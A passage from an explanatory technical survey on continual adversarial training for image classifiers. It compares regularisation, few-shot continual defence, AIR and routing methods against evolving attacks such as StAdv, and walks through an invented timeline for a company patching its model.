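| Glitch | 80.3 | 79.7 | 75.9 | 73.6 |
| Kaleidoscope | 30.1 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 39.9 |
| Mean of the eight core attacks | 49.6 | 51.8 | 51.4 | 51.3 |
| Union of all twelve attacks | 0.1 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| Clean | 91.1 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 83.2 |

Regularisation helps mainly against StAdv and ReColorAdv. On the eight core attacks, it raises accuracy by about two points with L2 training but not with L∞ training, and it slightly lowers accuracy under glitch with both. Union accuracy rises but stays below 6%, so an attacker who can choose among the twelve attacks still nearly always succeeds.

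The StAdv gains should be tested with a stronger attack. With the penalty doubled, the L2-trained network reached 48.2% accuracy against StAdv, compared with 2.1% for the unregularised network in the same experiment. But the test used a 20-step gradient search, and Mosbach and colleagues reported in 2018 that methods which pull the scores of clean and attacked images together can make gradient-based attacks overestimate robustness. The Lp results in the main experiment are more reliable because the team checked them with AutoAttack.

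The regulariser also raised union accuracy during fine-tuning for most of the 144 pairs of first and new attacks the team tried on ImageNette. The gain was 8.7 points when a network trained against StAdv was fine-tuned against kaleidoscope. Replacing the attacked images in the regulariser with randomly noisy ones had helped in the initial training, but it often lowered union accuracy during fine-tuning.

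### Learning from a handful of examples

Continual robust training assumes that the developer can run the new attack on the whole training set. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) instead uses ten labelled attacked images per class. The method keeps the original classifier and adds a second network to classify attacked images. This second network gets a new set of outputs for each new attack. With ten classes, for example, output 23 means class 3 under the second new attack. Fine-tuning takes four epochs and changes only the new outputs. To limit forgetting, the system stores the average features of each class under each attack. A small third network sets how much weight each of the two classifiers gets.

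On ImageNet-100, this system scored 82% to 84% under nine attacks and 88.1% on clean images. No adversarially trained network described so far comes close to that combination. But all nine attacks search for L∞ changes, and the attacker doesn't know about the defence, so the attack images target the original classifier rather than the combined system. An attacker who knew about the third network could try to make it rely on the original classifier, which gets almost every attacked image wrong. The main experiments include no such attack, so the scores are weak evidence of security once attackers learn how the system works. On CIFAR-10, under a more varied sequence of nine attacks that included L1, L2 and few-pixel changes, average accuracy over the attacks seen so far fell from 94.5% to 78.2%.

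*Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) addresses the case where the developer no longer has the old attack data. Its method, AIR, adds noise to the new attacked images or blends them together, then trains the updated network to give the same outputs on them as the previous version. Forgetting was worst when a weaker attack followed a stronger one. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on PGD and then on FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, kept only 17.1% accuracy under PGD. With AIR it kept 43.0%, about the same as with joint training on both. AIR needs a full labelled training set for each new attack, so it doesn't help when examples are scarce. AutoAttack would be a suitable test because AIR produces an ordinary classifier, but the main results use only PGD and FGSM.

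Later work has the same aim. *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (2024) keeps adding new kinds of adversarial examples to the training set. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) again found that a vision transformer's defence against past attacks weakened as training continued. To address this, it uses a fixed set of expert sub-networks and a growing number of routers that combine them. An attacker could also target the routers, so a convincing test would attack the routers and sub-networks together.

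### A timeline for one new attack

Suppose a company has released the L2-trained CIFAR-10 network, and attackers start submitting 1,000 warped images a day. The durations below are invented, except for the fine-tuning time, which comes from the experiment above.

| Days | Step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Attackers use the warp unnoticed | The company has no sign that anything is wrong |
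| 10–12 | Staff collect and label examples | The images arrive without labels or originals |
| 12–15 | Engineers write their own version of the attack | It has to cover what attackers really do |
| 15 | Fine-tuning runs for 3.5 hours | The network may forget L2 attacks |
| 15–16 | Testers check old and new attacks, then release the update | Averages can hide a failure |

In these 16 days, about 15,700 attacks would succeed against the unregularised network, which has 2.1% accuracy under StAdv. About 8,300 would succeed against the regularised one, if its measured accuracy of 48.2% holds. After the update, accuracy under StAdv is 65.1%, so roughly 350 attacks a day still succeed.

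Fine-tuning accounts for very little of the delay. Retraining from scratch on both attacks took 23.7 hours in the same study, so fine-tuning instead shortens the exposure by less than a day. The time saved would matter much more on ImageNet, where retraining could take weeks. In this example, the company would gain more from noticing the attack sooner, and continual robust training doesn't help with that.

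How the company learns of the attack therefore matters a lot. Dai, Xiang and colleagues describe three ways this can happen: researchers publish the attack, the company's own security team finds it, or an attacker discovers it first. In the first two cases, the company can immediately apply the attack to its own labelled training images. In the third, it may have to train on images that attackers send, and attackers who know this can submit misleading images to spoil the update. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) studies a delayed version of this threat, in which an attacker tampers with the data for one update to try to stop the model from learning properly in later ones.

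Before releasing an update, the company should rerun every old attack against the new weights, because attack images made for the previous version may no longer work even if the weakness remains. It should also check union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every one of these attacks. If the classifier runs on users' own machines, as an ad blocker does, each user stays exposed until they install the update.
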